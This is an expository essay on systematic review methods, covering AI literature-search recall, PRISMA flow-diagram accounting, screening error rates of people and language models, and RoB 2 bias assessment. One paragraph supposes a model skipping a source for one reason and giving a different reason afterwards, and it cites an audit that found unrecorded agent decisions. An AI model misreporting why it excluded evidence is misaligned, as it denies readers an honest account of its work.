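The comparison with Elicit is the most useful here because it tested Elicit and the original searches against the same benchmark, the studies that met a review's criteria. The original searches found 94.5% of the included studies on average. Elicit found some that those searches had missed, and about 42% of its results were eligible, compared with fewer than 8% for the original searches. That makes Elicit better for someone who wants a few good papers quickly. ChatGPT was also fast in the dental study, where its search and selection took 19 minutes of effective working time, while the two human reviewers needed 13 and 15 hours. Neither system would be safe to rely on for a question where the missing half of the trials might show the opposite result.

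The low figure from *TaxoBench* needs more caution, because experts cite many papers as background. For *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026), researchers extracted the Boolean strategies from published reviews, converted them to a standard form and ran them on OpenAlex, an open index of research. The strategies found only 24.5% of the works in the reviews' own reference lists. Some of the loss must come from the conversion and the change of database, but a search written by people can score about as badly as an AI agent on this kind of test. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) argues that human citation lists are no ground truth at all, since the papers that AI systems ranked highest scored better for relevance than the papers people had cited. This is a reasonable objection to using reference lists as a benchmark, but it has less force against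 the Elicit result, because a trial that meets a review's criteria belongs in the review even if other papers look more relevant.

The same paper shows that recall depends heavily on how many results a system keeps. Its best deep research method found 51.9% of the cited papers in its first 1,000 results, and every variant found more than 80% within 10,000. Human reviewers accept thousands of mostly irrelevant records because a shorter list would miss relevant studies. Readers can't tell from a report's 20 or 80 citations whether the system considered thousands of other sources or stopped at the first page of results, so the system also needs to record its search results.

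These scores may also become outdated quickly. Opus 5 was already available when Romanov and colleagues wrote up their tests of Opus 4.8. *TaxoBench* retested with three newer agents, and the best recall rose to only 25.1%. Most of that increase came from the newer agents listing more papers.

A model can also write the search strategy and leave an ordinary database to run it. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a language model wrote Boolean queries for PubMed on the questions of 81 published reviews. The queries found 62% of the target articles on average, and 87% when the researchers used a better prompt to break each question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. With that prompt, 62 of the 81 queries found every target article and three found none. The sample excluded reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, and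 all the reviews dated from 2012 to 2016, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Still, each query is a few lines of text that a librarian can check with PRESS and that anyone who knows the search date can run again. An assistant asked about the herbal extract could search PubMed and a trial register in this way, and save a copy of whatever it finds on the open web.

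## How does a review account for every source it found and dropped?

A search may return thousands of records for a review that includes only a dozen studies, and the PRISMA flow diagram accounts for the rest. *The PRISMA Statement for Reporting Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, which explained the 2009 version of PRISMA, noted that reviewers often gave readers very little detail about how they selected studies.

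### The boxes of the diagram

The template, *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram for new systematic reviews*, has two columns. Reviewers use the left one for databases and registers.

| Box | What reviewers enter |
|---|---|
| Records identified | The number from databases and from registers, if possible for each one separately |
| Records removed before screening | Duplicates, records that automation tools marked as ineligible, and records removed for other reasons |
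| Records screened | Records checked on title and abstract |
| Records excluded | Records that failed this check |
| Reports sought for retrieval | Full documents that the team tried to obtain |
| Reports not retrieved | Documents that it could not obtain, for instance because of a broken link |
| Reports assessed for eligibility | Documents checked in full |
| Reports excluded | The number excluded for each reason |
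| Included | The number of studies, and the number of reports of those studies |

The right-hand column is for websites, organisations, citation searching and similar methods. It has no screening boxes and goes straight from the records identified to the reports sought. *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page, 2022) explains that reviewers often find such material outside their normal screening process. With the 2009 diagram, many reviewers entered only the items that proved eligible. A team that browsed 200 web pages and used three would have reported three, but now it should report all 200 if it can count them.

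Google results belong in the right-hand column, while Google Scholar results can go in the left because Google Scholar is a database. Neither lets users view more than 1,000 results per search, even if it displays a higher total. A team that decides to look at only the first 100 results should enter 100.

According to a note below the diagram, reviewers who used automation tools should also state how many records a human excluded and how many a tool excluded. Without that split, a reader can't tell whether a person looked at the rejected records.

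### The sums for an AI answer

At each stage, the number of items that enter should equal the number dropped plus the number that go on:

$$N_{\text{in}} = N_{\text{dropped}} + N_{\text{on}}$$

Suppose an AI assistant runs six queries about the herbal extract from the earlier example and gets ten results for each.

| Stage | In | Dropped | On |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 60 | 14 | 46 |
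| Screen on title and snippet | 46 | 31 | 15 |
| Open the page | 15 | 3 not accessible | 12 |
| Read the page | 12 | 3 wrong population, 2 no outcome data, 2 not primary research | 5 |

The five remaining reports describe four studies, because one trial appeared both as a preprint and as a journal article. Anyone can check the account by confirming that 14 + 31 + 3 + 7 + 5 = 60. No person screened anything here, so under the note on automation all 31 exclusions at screening count as the tool's.

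The numbers add up only when counted in reports. Excluding seven of the 12 reports leaves five, which cover four studies. If the assistant gave only the number of studies, one report would seem to be missing. Rethlefsen and Page have seen this problem in published diagrams. In one, the reviewers assessed 50 reports, excluded 40 and included eight studies, two of which had two reports each. The last box of the 2020 template therefore has one line for studies and another for reports.

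The exclusion reason "no relevant outcome data" in the example is also too vague. Page and colleagues advise against it because it can mean either that a study never measured the outcome or that it did but left out the result. One of the two excluded trials might have recorded only how severe the colds were, while the other might have recorded how long they lasted but not reported the figure, perhaps because the extract made no difference. A reader would want to know about the second trial even though it provides no figure for the review.

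### Mistakes in published diagrams

*Quality of flow diagram in systematic review and/or meta-analysis* (Vu-Ngoc, Elawady and colleagues, 2018) examined 154 reviews published between 2004 and 2015. Only 78 had a flow diagram. Of those, 12% omitted the total number of records identified, 73% omitted the number from each database, and 45% gave no reasons for excluding full-text articles. About half did not show how many records remained after duplicates were removed.

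Diagrams have since become nearly universal, judging by the reviews whose searches Rethlefsen and colleagues tried to rerun. But a complete diagram is only weak evidence of a good review. In the sample of 78, the correlation between the diagram's completeness and the quality of the review's methods was 0.32, so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

Reviewers also mix up what they are counting. Hind and Booth (2007), in *Do health technology assessments comply with QUOROM diagram guidance?*, looked at 87 reviews from a British government programme. Of the 43 that had a diagram, only 20 showed how the number of citations related to the number of studies. Many of the programme's researchers were highly experienced, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the problem.

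The counts in some flow diagrams don't add up. In one completed copy of the *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram for new systematic reviews*, which Springer Nature hosts as a supplementary file, the reviewers identified 160 records and removed 50 before screening. That leaves 110, but they report screening 135, the figure they would get by subtracting only the 25 duplicates. They also sought 40 reports and failed to retrieve five, yet report assessing all 40. In a second *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram* from the same publisher, removing 54 duplicates from 268 records should leave 214, but the reviewers report screening 209, and the diagram doesn't account for the other five.

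Discrepancies in a review's counts may be typing errors with no effect on the results, but they can also concern the studies themselves. *The Campbell Collaboration’s systematic review of school-based anti-bullying interventions*, a critique of that review, found that the review reported 88 newly included studies in one place and 79 in another, and gave results for only 74, without explaining the missing ones.

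### What counts as screened or read?

The PRISMA boxes are designed for reviews in which someone makes a decision about every record. An AI agent may receive ten search results at once, open two and never consider the other eight individually. Calling those eight "excluded" would suggest a judgement that the agent may not have made. The agent could instead report two numbers, one for results that it judged ineligible against a stated criterion and one for results that it saw but did not open. In the example, the 31 dropped results might be nine that the agent judged ineligible and 22 that it did not open.

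A search snippet also gives less information than an abstract. It may be a sentence or two that the search engine picked because it matched the query, and it may not mention the type of study or its participants. A result with only a title can still count as screened, since a title alone makes a record, but the system should label the count "screened on title and snippet" so that readers don't assume it saw an abstract.

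Partly read pages need a separate line. Many systems give the model only the beginning of a long document, or only passages that seem to match the question. If the text stops before the results table, the model may conclude that a trial has no outcome data when the data are on the next page. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability in AI applications, started with 4,512 records and judged that reading all 642 candidates in full would be disproportionate. It added a stage that covered only introductions and conclusions, and reported this separately from the standard PRISMA stages. An assistant could similarly report, for example, that it read eight pages in full and four in part.

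A language model may also use facts it learned in training. No search identified them, so they don't belong among the records. If the model recalls a particular trial, it can search for that trial by name, and the result can go in the right-hand column of the flow diagram, where reviewers already put studies they heard about from a contact. If it can't find the document, the trial counts as not retrieved, and the model should not report the trial's findings as evidence.

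General background from training is harder to count, because it may come from no particular document. Reviewers have a similar problem with works they cite for context. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites more works than the 38 studies in its flow diagram, and its authors say that all their quantitative statements concern only those 38. An assistant could likewise mark the sentences in its answer that aren't based on any source it opened.

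Duplicates are harder to handle on the web because one document often has several addresses. *WebSearch — NAS Systematic Review Standards* (2026), a published log of a single web search, lists four selected results, from the publisher's catalogue, the publisher's opening pages, a government library and PubMed. All four lead to the same report. The log's numbers also don't add up. Its header gives ten results returned, four selected and three rejected, with no explanation for the other three. A program that compared the three numbers would have caught this.

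### A contrary trial among the 31

The numbers in a flow diagram can add up even when a decision to drop a source was bad. Suppose that the 31 results dropped at the screening stage include one of the six larger trials of the herbal extract, which had 300 patients and found no difference between the groups. The model dropped it because its snippet mentions "upper respiratory symptoms" but not colds.

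| | Trial dropped | Trial kept |
|---|---|---|
| Results dropped on title and snippet | 31 | 30 |
| Pages sought | 15 | 16 |
| Pages read | 12 | 13 |
| Reports included | 5 | 6 |
| Studies included | 4 | 5 |
| Average benefit | 1 day | 0.4 days |

Both columns add up, so nobody could tell from the totals which version was right. With the larger trial kept, the average over 500 patients is $(200 \times 1 + 300 \times 0)/500 = 0.4$ days. The other five larger trials never appeared in the search results, so they are not in any box.

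*Breathing Exercises as Adjunct Therapy in Adult Asthma* (Crespo-Lessmann, Vélez-Segovia and colleagues, 2026) originally reported 3,819 records, or 2,941 after removing duplicates. The team sought 378 reports, assessed 72 and included six studies. Every subtraction is correct, and the six categories of exclusion add up to the right total of 66. But when the team audited its work in October 2026, it found nine more eligible trials, and the revised review includes 15 studies.

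The reviewers had categorised one of the nine trials as "paediatric population", although its participants were aged 30 to 65. Three others were missing from the selection with no recorded reason. The remaining five appeared in a new PubMed search of the same years as the original. The team no longer had its decisions on individual records, so it couldn't tell whether the first search had missed these five or someone had rejected them. The nine trials include most of the review's comparisons between breathing exercises and another active treatment, where the results were more mixed than in comparisons with usual care.

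The original diagram did contain one warning, which was that the team had failed to retrieve 306 of the 378 reports it sought (81%). Readers could not tell which trials were missing, but they could see that the review rested on a small part of what looked relevant. An unusually large number in one box can therefore be informative even when all the totals agree. In the AI example, three inaccessible pages out of 15 would be less worrying, though a careful assistant would still give their titles.

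### Software that records the counts

*PRISMA2020* is a package and web app that draws the flow diagram from numbers the reviewers supply. It saves work, but the reviewers still have to keep the records behind those numbers. The counts in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* add up at every step, but its authors could only describe their nine full-text exclusions by category because they had not kept the individual records. Without them, nobody can compile the list of excluded studies that the PRISMA 2020 guideline calls for.

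*ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an AI system released in October 2026, is designed to follow the PRISMA stages from search to data extraction and records its decisions as it makes them. It searches PubMed, OpenAlex and the preprint server arXiv, and saves the query, settings and number of results for each. A language model then gives every record one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include", with a one-sentence reason that includes the deciding rule. Only the two "exclude" labels remove a record. Uncertain cases go on to full-text review, as do records for which the call to the model fails.

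The system also checks that the words the model quotes to support its decision appear in the title or abstract. If they don't, it flags the exclusion for a person to inspect, but the record stays excluded unless someone reverses the decision. At full-text review, the model receives up to the first 400,000 characters of each paper, which is longer than nearly any journal article.

In a trial run on uses of language models in biomedicine, ReviewPilot started with 3,000 records and kept 1,705 after screening. It could not retrieve 336 papers, failed to extract data from seven and excluded 21 on full text, which leaves 1,341. The counts add up, but the system took at most 1,000 results from each of its three sources, so the starting figure of 3,000 reflects that limit and doesn't indicate how much literature exists. The diagram also tracks individual records through to the last box, so a study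 published in two papers could count as two included studies. PRISMA has no box for papers that a system retrieved but could not process, and the diagram groups the seven failures with the papers not retrieved.

Xue and colleagues also tested the screening on 5,614 records that experts had already sorted, of which the experts had kept 854. They report averages over the included and excluded records, not the share of relevant records that ReviewPilot found. That share follows from two of their figures. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna as the model, the average recall over the two groups was 0.861, and the system kept 27.4% of all records. If $r$ is the share of the experts' 854 records that it kept, and $s$ is the share of the other 4,760 that it dropped, then

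$$\frac{r+s}{2} = 0.861 \quad\text{and}\quad 854r + 4760(1-s) = 0.274 \times 5614,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.89$. ReviewPilot dropped about 97 of the 854 records that the experts had kept. With the other two models it dropped about 9% and 13%. Some of these records would probably have failed at full text anyway, but the losses are large enough to matter, and a flow diagram of the same run would still have added up.

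The researchers also tested a simpler method, giving the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model a single prompt containing the criteria. This dropped about 5% of the experts' records, compared with 13% for ReviewPilot using the same model. But it also kept 45% of all records for full-text review, compared with 26% for ReviewPilot. ReviewPilot scored higher overall because it rejected far more irrelevant papers, but a team that cared most about not missing a study might prefer the single prompt.

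ReviewPilot's main advantage over a diagram alone is that users can look up any excluded record, read why it was excluded and reverse the decision. In each of two trial projects, a researcher inspected 22 screening decisions, reinstating four studies of medical exams in the biomedical project and three papers in the other. The system kept the original decisions alongside the corrections.

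## Who decides what is left out, and should the exclusions be listed?

ReviewPilot users can reverse a wrong exclusion, but only if they notice it among hundreds of rejected records. Review teams try to catch such mistakes during screening. Two people read each title and abstract and decide separately whether the study might meet the criteria. They discuss any disagreements and, if necessary, ask a third person to settle them. They do the same with the full texts.

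*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for having two reviewers screen each record. The second reviewer catches careless mistakes, and comparing decisions helps the team apply its criteria consistently. But reviewers discuss only the records they disagree about, so if both reject the same eligible trial, neither has a reason to look at it again.

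### How much a second screener catches

Gartlehner and colleagues measured the benefit of a second screener in a randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (2020). They recruited volunteers through Cochrane Crowd, a platform where members of the public help to sort research records. After a training exercise, each volunteer screened 100 randomly assigned abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. The researchers compared the volunteers' decisions with those of two published reviews. Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues report in a conference poster that 280 of the 491 volunteers qualified. These 280 came from 60 countries and made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract.

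| | One screener | Two screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies missed (95% confidence interval) | 13.4% (8.8% to 19.4%) | 2.5% (1.2% to 4.9%) |
| Irrelevant abstracts kept | 20.8% | 31.3% |

Adding a second screener kept about 11 of every 100 relevant studies from being missed. It also took more time, because everything was screened twice and 50% more irrelevant abstracts had to be checked in full.

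Professional reviewers may do better than volunteers. Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected four evaluations in which nine reviewers carried out 23 single screenings. The screenings missed a median of 5% of the relevant studies, with a range of 0% to 58%. The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the other three.

For seven of these screenings, researchers recalculated the meta-analysis without the missed studies. The results changed substantially for three, all done by the same person, who had more than two years' experience but less than the colleague on the same project. In one review this person missed 11 of 19 studies. Experienced reviewers did the other four screenings, and their omissions made little or no difference to the results.

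These miss rates are probably underestimates. In three of the four evaluations, "relevant" meant the studies that two screeners had identified between them, so a study that both had missed didn't count as a miss.

### When both screeners make the same mistake

Suppose each screener misses a share $p$ of the relevant studies. If their mistakes are independent, both miss $p^2$. If the mistakes have a correlation of $r$, the share that both miss is

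$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

The second term is the covariance of two yes-or-no variables, each with variance $p(1-p)$. For screeners who each miss 10%, the correlation makes a large difference.

| Correlation between mistakes | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

If volunteers in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues had made errors independently, both members of a pair would have missed $0.134^2$, or 1.8%, of the relevant studies. Pairs actually missed 2.5%, which implies a correlation of about 0.06 between the two volunteers' errors, if a pair lost a study only when both rejected it. The confidence interval for the 2.5% would allow a correlation as high as 0.27.

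Correlated mistakes often have a shared cause. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) describes an orthopaedic review in which pairs of screeners wrongly rejected 11 of 134 eligible publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative. A second screener who reads the same abstract lacks the same information as the first. The review team recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of the included studies. This was only one review, and Affengruber and colleagues rated the study that examined it at high risk of bias.

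Shared training can have the same effect. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a continually updated review, Cochrane Crowd volunteers missed 14 of the 123 eligible studies. The reviewers partly blamed their training module, which had only five practice records for a complicated set of criteria.

Two runs of the same language model have nearly everything in common, so they tend to miss the same studies. Suppose that, out of 100 relevant studies, a model always drops eight and drops each of another four half the time. One run misses ten on average. A second run finds only one of those ten on average, so both runs miss the other nine, and the correlation between their misses is 0.89. Even after a hundred runs, the eight studies that the model always drops would still be missing.

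Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small model to screen for one review and found that it made identical decisions on every run. A second run would therefore recover nothing that the first had missed. Agreement between runs is a sign of consistency but weak evidence of accuracy.

Two different models might do better, but how often they would make the same mistakes is largely guesswork. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student feedback, used one model from DeepSeek and one from Mistral to screen records, and neither saw the other's decisions. The reviewers warned that models may make the same mistakes, but did not estimate how often. They sent disagreements and records without abstracts to a person, so a person would not routinely see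 a study that both models had confidently rejected.

Anyone with a set of records that experts have sorted could estimate the correlation between two models' misses. If each model missed 20 of 200 relevant studies, and 11 of the missed studies were the same for both, the joint miss rate would be 5.5% and the correlation 0.5. Developers who publish each model's miss rate could easily add the number of studies that both missed.

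Giving the second screener different information may help more than choosing a different model. In the herbal extract example, another model given the same snippet about "upper respiratory symptoms" could easily drop the same trial, while a screener that opened the page would probably find that the patients had colds.

### How well language models screen

The best-known claim that a model can outperform people comes from Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. They tested their system, otto-SR, on 32,357 records from five reviews and compared it with graduate-level researchers. Otto-SR missed 3.3% of the studies that the original reviewers had included after reading the full text, while the researchers missed 18.3%. Both correctly rejected about 98% of the other records.

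Cao and colleagues then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, screening 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, and found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64. Two people checked every discrepancy. The new meta-analyses gained a statistically significant result in two reviews and lost one in another. Because the reviews were also being updated, some of the extra studies may have been published after the original reviews, so the gap of 50 doesn't measure how many the original authors overlooked.

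The researchers also missed a high share of relevant studies, at 18.3%. The volunteers in Gartlehner's trial missed 13.4%, and experienced reviewers missed a median of 3% in the evaluations that Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected. The reviews and the definitions of a relevant study differed, so the comparison is rough, but otto-SR's lead might shrink against a stronger team. Two volunteers working together missed about the same share as otto-SR.

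Cao and colleagues' first abstract, from June 2025, described a workflow from the initial search to the analysis. The revised abstract describes automating only screening, data extraction and risk-of-bias assessment. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how well otto-SR would find the records to be screened.

Outsiders have had little chance to test these claims. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for librarians, the tool had not been released publicly in 2026. The librarian who compiled the page had spoken to the developers but could not assess the tool without access to it.

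Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*. They examined 229 studies covering 440 tests of models on review tasks. In all but one of the tests, the researchers did not report locking the test set before they optimised their prompts. If they adjusted the prompts after seeing the scores, the model could do well on those records and worse on new ones. Lai and colleagues do not single out otto-SR, and Cao is a co-author of the paper.

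In their evaluation of ReviewPilot, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they refined its screening procedure using scores from the same records they later reported on. They also ran each model only once. ReviewPilot's miss rate of about 11% with gpt-6-luna may therefore be optimistic.

Two other evaluations from 2026 also reported higher miss rates than otto-SR. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested AgentSLR, which used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to screen studies of seven pathogens. Yamoah and colleagues tested their small model.

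| Screener | Records | Relevant studies missed |
|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 32,357, from five reviews | 3.3% |
| Researchers in the same test | The same five reviews | 18.3% |
| Yamoah and colleagues' model | 8,277, from one review | 8.8% |
| ReviewPilot with gpt-6-luna | 5,614, on four pathogens | About 11% |
| AgentSLR with gpt-oss-120b | Studies of seven pathogens | 28%, possibly more |

The 8.8% miss rate is based on very few studies. The published rates are consistent with a test in which the model missed three of only 34 relevant records, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%.

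AgentSLR's reported recall is 0.72, but for several pathogens its F1 score doesn't match the value calculated from the precision and recall listed beside it. The reported figures may be averages of the scores for included and excluded records, like ReviewPilot's. If so, the system probably missed more than 28% of the relevant studies, since its settings favoured rejecting irrelevant ones.

According to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening*, Cochrane requires a tool that replaces human screening to find 99% of relevant studies, though some researchers accept 95%. None of the systems in the table reached 99%, and only otto-SR passed 95%. The pairs of volunteers in Gartlehner's trial found 97.5%, which is also between the two thresholds.

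An everyday assistant also has a harder task than most of these systems did, because it usually has to write its own criteria. In the ReviewPilot test, Xue and colleagues supplied five inclusion criteria and six exclusion criteria. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 422 published meta-analyses and found that AI-written criteria could differ significantly from the experts'. They also found that retrieving more of the right articles didn't guarantee better screening. A system can apply its criteria perfectly and still exclude the wrong studies if the criteria don't fit the question.

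### The published list of excluded studies

Readers may disagree with the results of even careful screening. Under item 16b of PRISMA 2020, reviewers should therefore cite the excluded studies that a reader might expect to find in the review and explain why each was excluded. They need not list every irrelevant record. Cochrane reviews have a table for these studies, called "Characteristics of excluded studies". A missing list counts as a critical weakness in AMSTAR 2.

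Waffenschmidt and colleagues' review shows how a reader could use such a list. They obtained 22 full texts, excluded 18 and listed the exclusions in an appendix. Three contained no relevant evaluation, four involved students or people without screening experience, and 11 gave no usable figure for missed studies. A reader who wanted to know how well beginners screen could look up the four. The 11 are more worrying, because some of them may have compared single with double screening without reporting how many studies were missed.

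Nearly half of the older flow diagrams that Vu-Ngoc and colleagues checked gave no reasons for excluding full-text articles, although some of the reviews may have given reasons elsewhere.

The asthma review by Crespo-Lessmann and colleagues wrongly excluded a trial of adults as paediatric. A reader with a list of the excluded trials and the reasons could have found the mistake by opening the trial's paper. The list would not have helped with the trials that had disappeared from the selection without a recorded reason.

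A list of full-text exclusions also omits the records that reviewers rejected on title and abstract, the stage at which most records are excluded. Such a list would not have included the 11 orthopaedic publications. Reference lists were a better safeguard in that case because the team could compare them with its own selection.

### What a list would add to an AI answer

Xue and colleagues observe that general deep research tools don't show which papers they excluded or why. A commercial workflow from Elicit gives reasons for exclusion, so the feature is feasible. For the herbal extract, part of a list of exclusions might look like this.

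| Source | Stage | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trial with 300 patients | Title and snippet | Not about colds: "upper respiratory symptoms" |
| Trial with 80 children | Full text | Wrong population: adults only |
| Trial with 120 adults | Full text | Measured how long colds lasted but gave no result |
| Trial with 90 adults | Not retrieved | Page not accessible |

A reader who knows that a cold is an upper respiratory infection could question the first line immediately. The third line might prompt someone to look for the missing result. Under the usual rules for systematic reviews, the first trial might not be listed, because the assistant dropped it before reading the full text. An AI system should therefore also list what it drops at that earlier stage, especially since it often has only a snippet to read.

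Exclusion lists collected from many answers could also reveal a pattern in what a tool leaves out. In Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Cochrane's editor-in-chief complains that nobody can check whether a proprietary tool disproportionately includes trials favourable to one drug company. If the tool listed the trials it excluded, a researcher could compare their results and sponsors with those of the included trials.

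The most obvious objection to listing every exclusion is length. Affengruber and colleagues screened 3,750 records and read 124 full texts, so a complete list would have had more than 3,700 entries. They listed only the full-text exclusions, about 120. An assistant could show the three or four most borderline exclusions in its answer and put the rest in a linked file. But choosing which are borderline takes judgement, and a model may assign its highest confidence to its worst mistakes. A person could check for these by sampling the linked file.

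A model may also drop a source for one reason and give another afterwards. It might skip a page because the page ranked 14th, then answer, when asked, that the trial was too small. Recording the reason at the time of the decision reduces the opportunity for this, though the recorded reason may still not be the real one. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *PARIS*, audited two runs of their own review system, which was designed to keep records, and found unrecorded decisions and counts that changed as one agent passed work to another.

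I think this objection is weaker than it sounds, because a reader can check whether a stated reason is true without knowing whether it was the real one. If the assistant says it excluded a trial for enrolling children, the reader can check whether the trial did. If so, the reader can also check whether the protocol listed that criterion and whether the included trials meet it. Suppose the assistant excludes a large negative trial for lasting only six weeks but includes a small positive one that lasted four. Both durations are accurate, and comparing them shows that the assistant applied its rule unevenly.

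It is harder to answer the objection that a list of exclusions can't include sources the search never retrieved. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a medical library, told The New Republic that AI gives a "false sense that everything has been searched" when the tools don't have access to all the databases (*How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool*). A long list of rejected sources could strengthen that impression. Five of the six larger trials of the herbal extract never appeared in the assistant's results, so they couldn't have been listed as exclusions.

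If a search finds half of the relevant studies and the model keeps 97% of those, the answer uses 48.5% of the relevant studies. Perfect screening would raise this only to 50%. The assistant should therefore list the sources it did not search at the top of its exclusions, starting in this case with the trial registers.

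## How do reviewers judge whether the included studies can be believed?

A good search and careful screening can still leave a review with unreliable studies. If a team weights trials only by size, a badly run trial counts as much as a sound one with the same number of patients. Cochrane recommends a tool called RoB 2 for assessing the risk of bias in randomised trials. In *RoB 2*, Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) define bias as a systematic departure from the effect that a large, flawless randomised trial would show.

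### Five domains and a set of questions

RoB 2 divides the possible sources of bias in a trial into five domains. Assessors must cover all five and may not add others.

| Domain | What assessors look for |
|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Whether chance decided who got which treatment, and whether staff could foresee the next assignment |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Whether patients or carers departed from the plan because they were in a trial, and whether the analysis dealt with this properly |
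| Missing outcome data | Whether patients dropped out for reasons connected with their results |
| Measurement of the outcome | Whether the person judging the outcome knew which treatment the patient had received |
| Selection of the reported result | Whether the researchers chose the published figure from several because of what it showed |

For each domain, assessors answer a few fairly factual "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information. An algorithm uses the answers to propose a judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. Assessors can override it if they give a reason. The full guidance, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), also recommends supporting each answer with a short quotation from the trial report where possible.

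The overall judgement is usually the worst of the five domain judgements. A result is at low risk only if all five domains are, and at high risk if any domain is. Assessors can also choose high risk when several domains raise some concerns that together substantially lower their confidence in the result.

### One trial through two domains

Suppose one of the four small trials of the herbal extract gave 25 patients the extract and another 25 nothing. All 50 kept a diary of how long their colds lasted. An assessor might record the first domain, randomisation, like this.

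| Question | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Was the allocation sequence random? | Yes | "We used computer-generated random numbers" |
| Was it concealed until patients had joined? | No information | The paper does not mention who held the list |
| Do differences between the groups suggest a problem? | No | Ages and first-day symptoms were similar |

The algorithm's proposed judgement is "some concerns", because the paper gives no information about concealment. A doctor who could see that the next patient enrolled would get the extract might hold that place for someone with a mild cold. Higgins and colleagues describe a 1948 trial of anticoagulants after heart attacks in which something similar may have happened. Patients admitted on odd dates received the drug, and those admitted on even dates received the usual treatment. The trial included 589 patients from odd dates and 442 from even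 dates, which suggests that investigators steered patients towards the new drug.

The fourth domain is measurement of the outcome.

| Question | Answer | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Was the method of measurement inappropriate? | Probably no | Patients filled in a daily diary |
| Could measurement have differed between the groups? | No | Both groups used the same diary |
| Did those judging the outcome know the treatment? | Yes | "Controls received no treatment", and patients timed their own colds |
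| Could this have influenced their judgement? | Yes | Patients decided for themselves when a cold was over |
| Is it likely that it did? | Probably yes | "Most participants regularly used herbal remedies" |

These answers put the domain at high risk, so the trial's result on the length of colds is at high risk overall, whatever the other three domains show. A convincing placebo would have changed the third answer to no and the domain to low risk. Trials of acupuncture for pain show how much this can matter. They tend to find a benefit over no treatment, but no important benefit over sham acupuncture when patients don't know which they are getting. Higgins and colleagues cite evidence that, across many trials, odds ratios were exaggerated by 34% on average when outcome assessors knew which treatment patients had received.

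Reviewers use RoB 2 to judge one result at a time, not a whole trial. If the same trial had also measured the amount of virus with an automated test, the patients' beliefs could hardly have influenced the reading, so reviewers would rate the fourth domain at low risk of bias for that outcome.

### From single results to the whole body of evidence

Sterne and colleagues recommend that reviewers group results by risk of bias in the meta-analysis. Suppose the four small trials of the extract had no placebo and were at high risk of bias, while the six larger trials had a placebo and were at low risk. The review would then show a benefit of one day in the high-risk trials and none in the low-risk trials. A reader would learn much more from this than from the overall average of a tenth of a day.

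Reviewers also use these judgements in GRADE, a method for rating the certainty of a whole body of evidence from high to very low. Risk of bias is one of the domains GRADE covers (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*). If a review contained only the four small trials, their flaws would be a strong reason to lower the rating. In a review of all ten trials, the flaws would matter much less, because the flawed trials would supply only 200 of the 2,000 patients.

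For studies that did not randomise patients, reviewers can use a related tool, ROBINS-I. The main additional worry is confounding, which arises when something affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. For example, doctors might prescribe a drug mostly to patients who were likely to recover anyway. Reviewers should also use ROBINS-I for a trial whose randomisation failed and whose authors tried to correct for this in the analysis.

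### How far trained assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of cases on which assessors agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two assessors agree on 60 of 100 trials and would agree on 50 by chance, kappa is $(0.6-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.2$.

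For *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four people independently assess the main outcome of 70 trials.

| Judgement | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Overall | 0.16 |
| Randomisation process | 0.45 |
| Deviations, for the effect of being assigned a treatment | 0.04 |
| Deviations, for the effect of keeping to it | 0.21 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.22 |
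| Selection of the reported result | 0.30 |

The researchers describe 0.16 as slight agreement and 0.45 as moderate. Applying the tool took an average of 28 minutes per outcome, and they found it demanding even for people with substantial systematic review experience.

Two assessors can agree on most trials and still have a low kappa. If each calls 90% of trials low risk, they will agree on 82% by chance ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), so agreeing on 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. But the few trials on which they differ may be the flawed ones that the review needs to identify.

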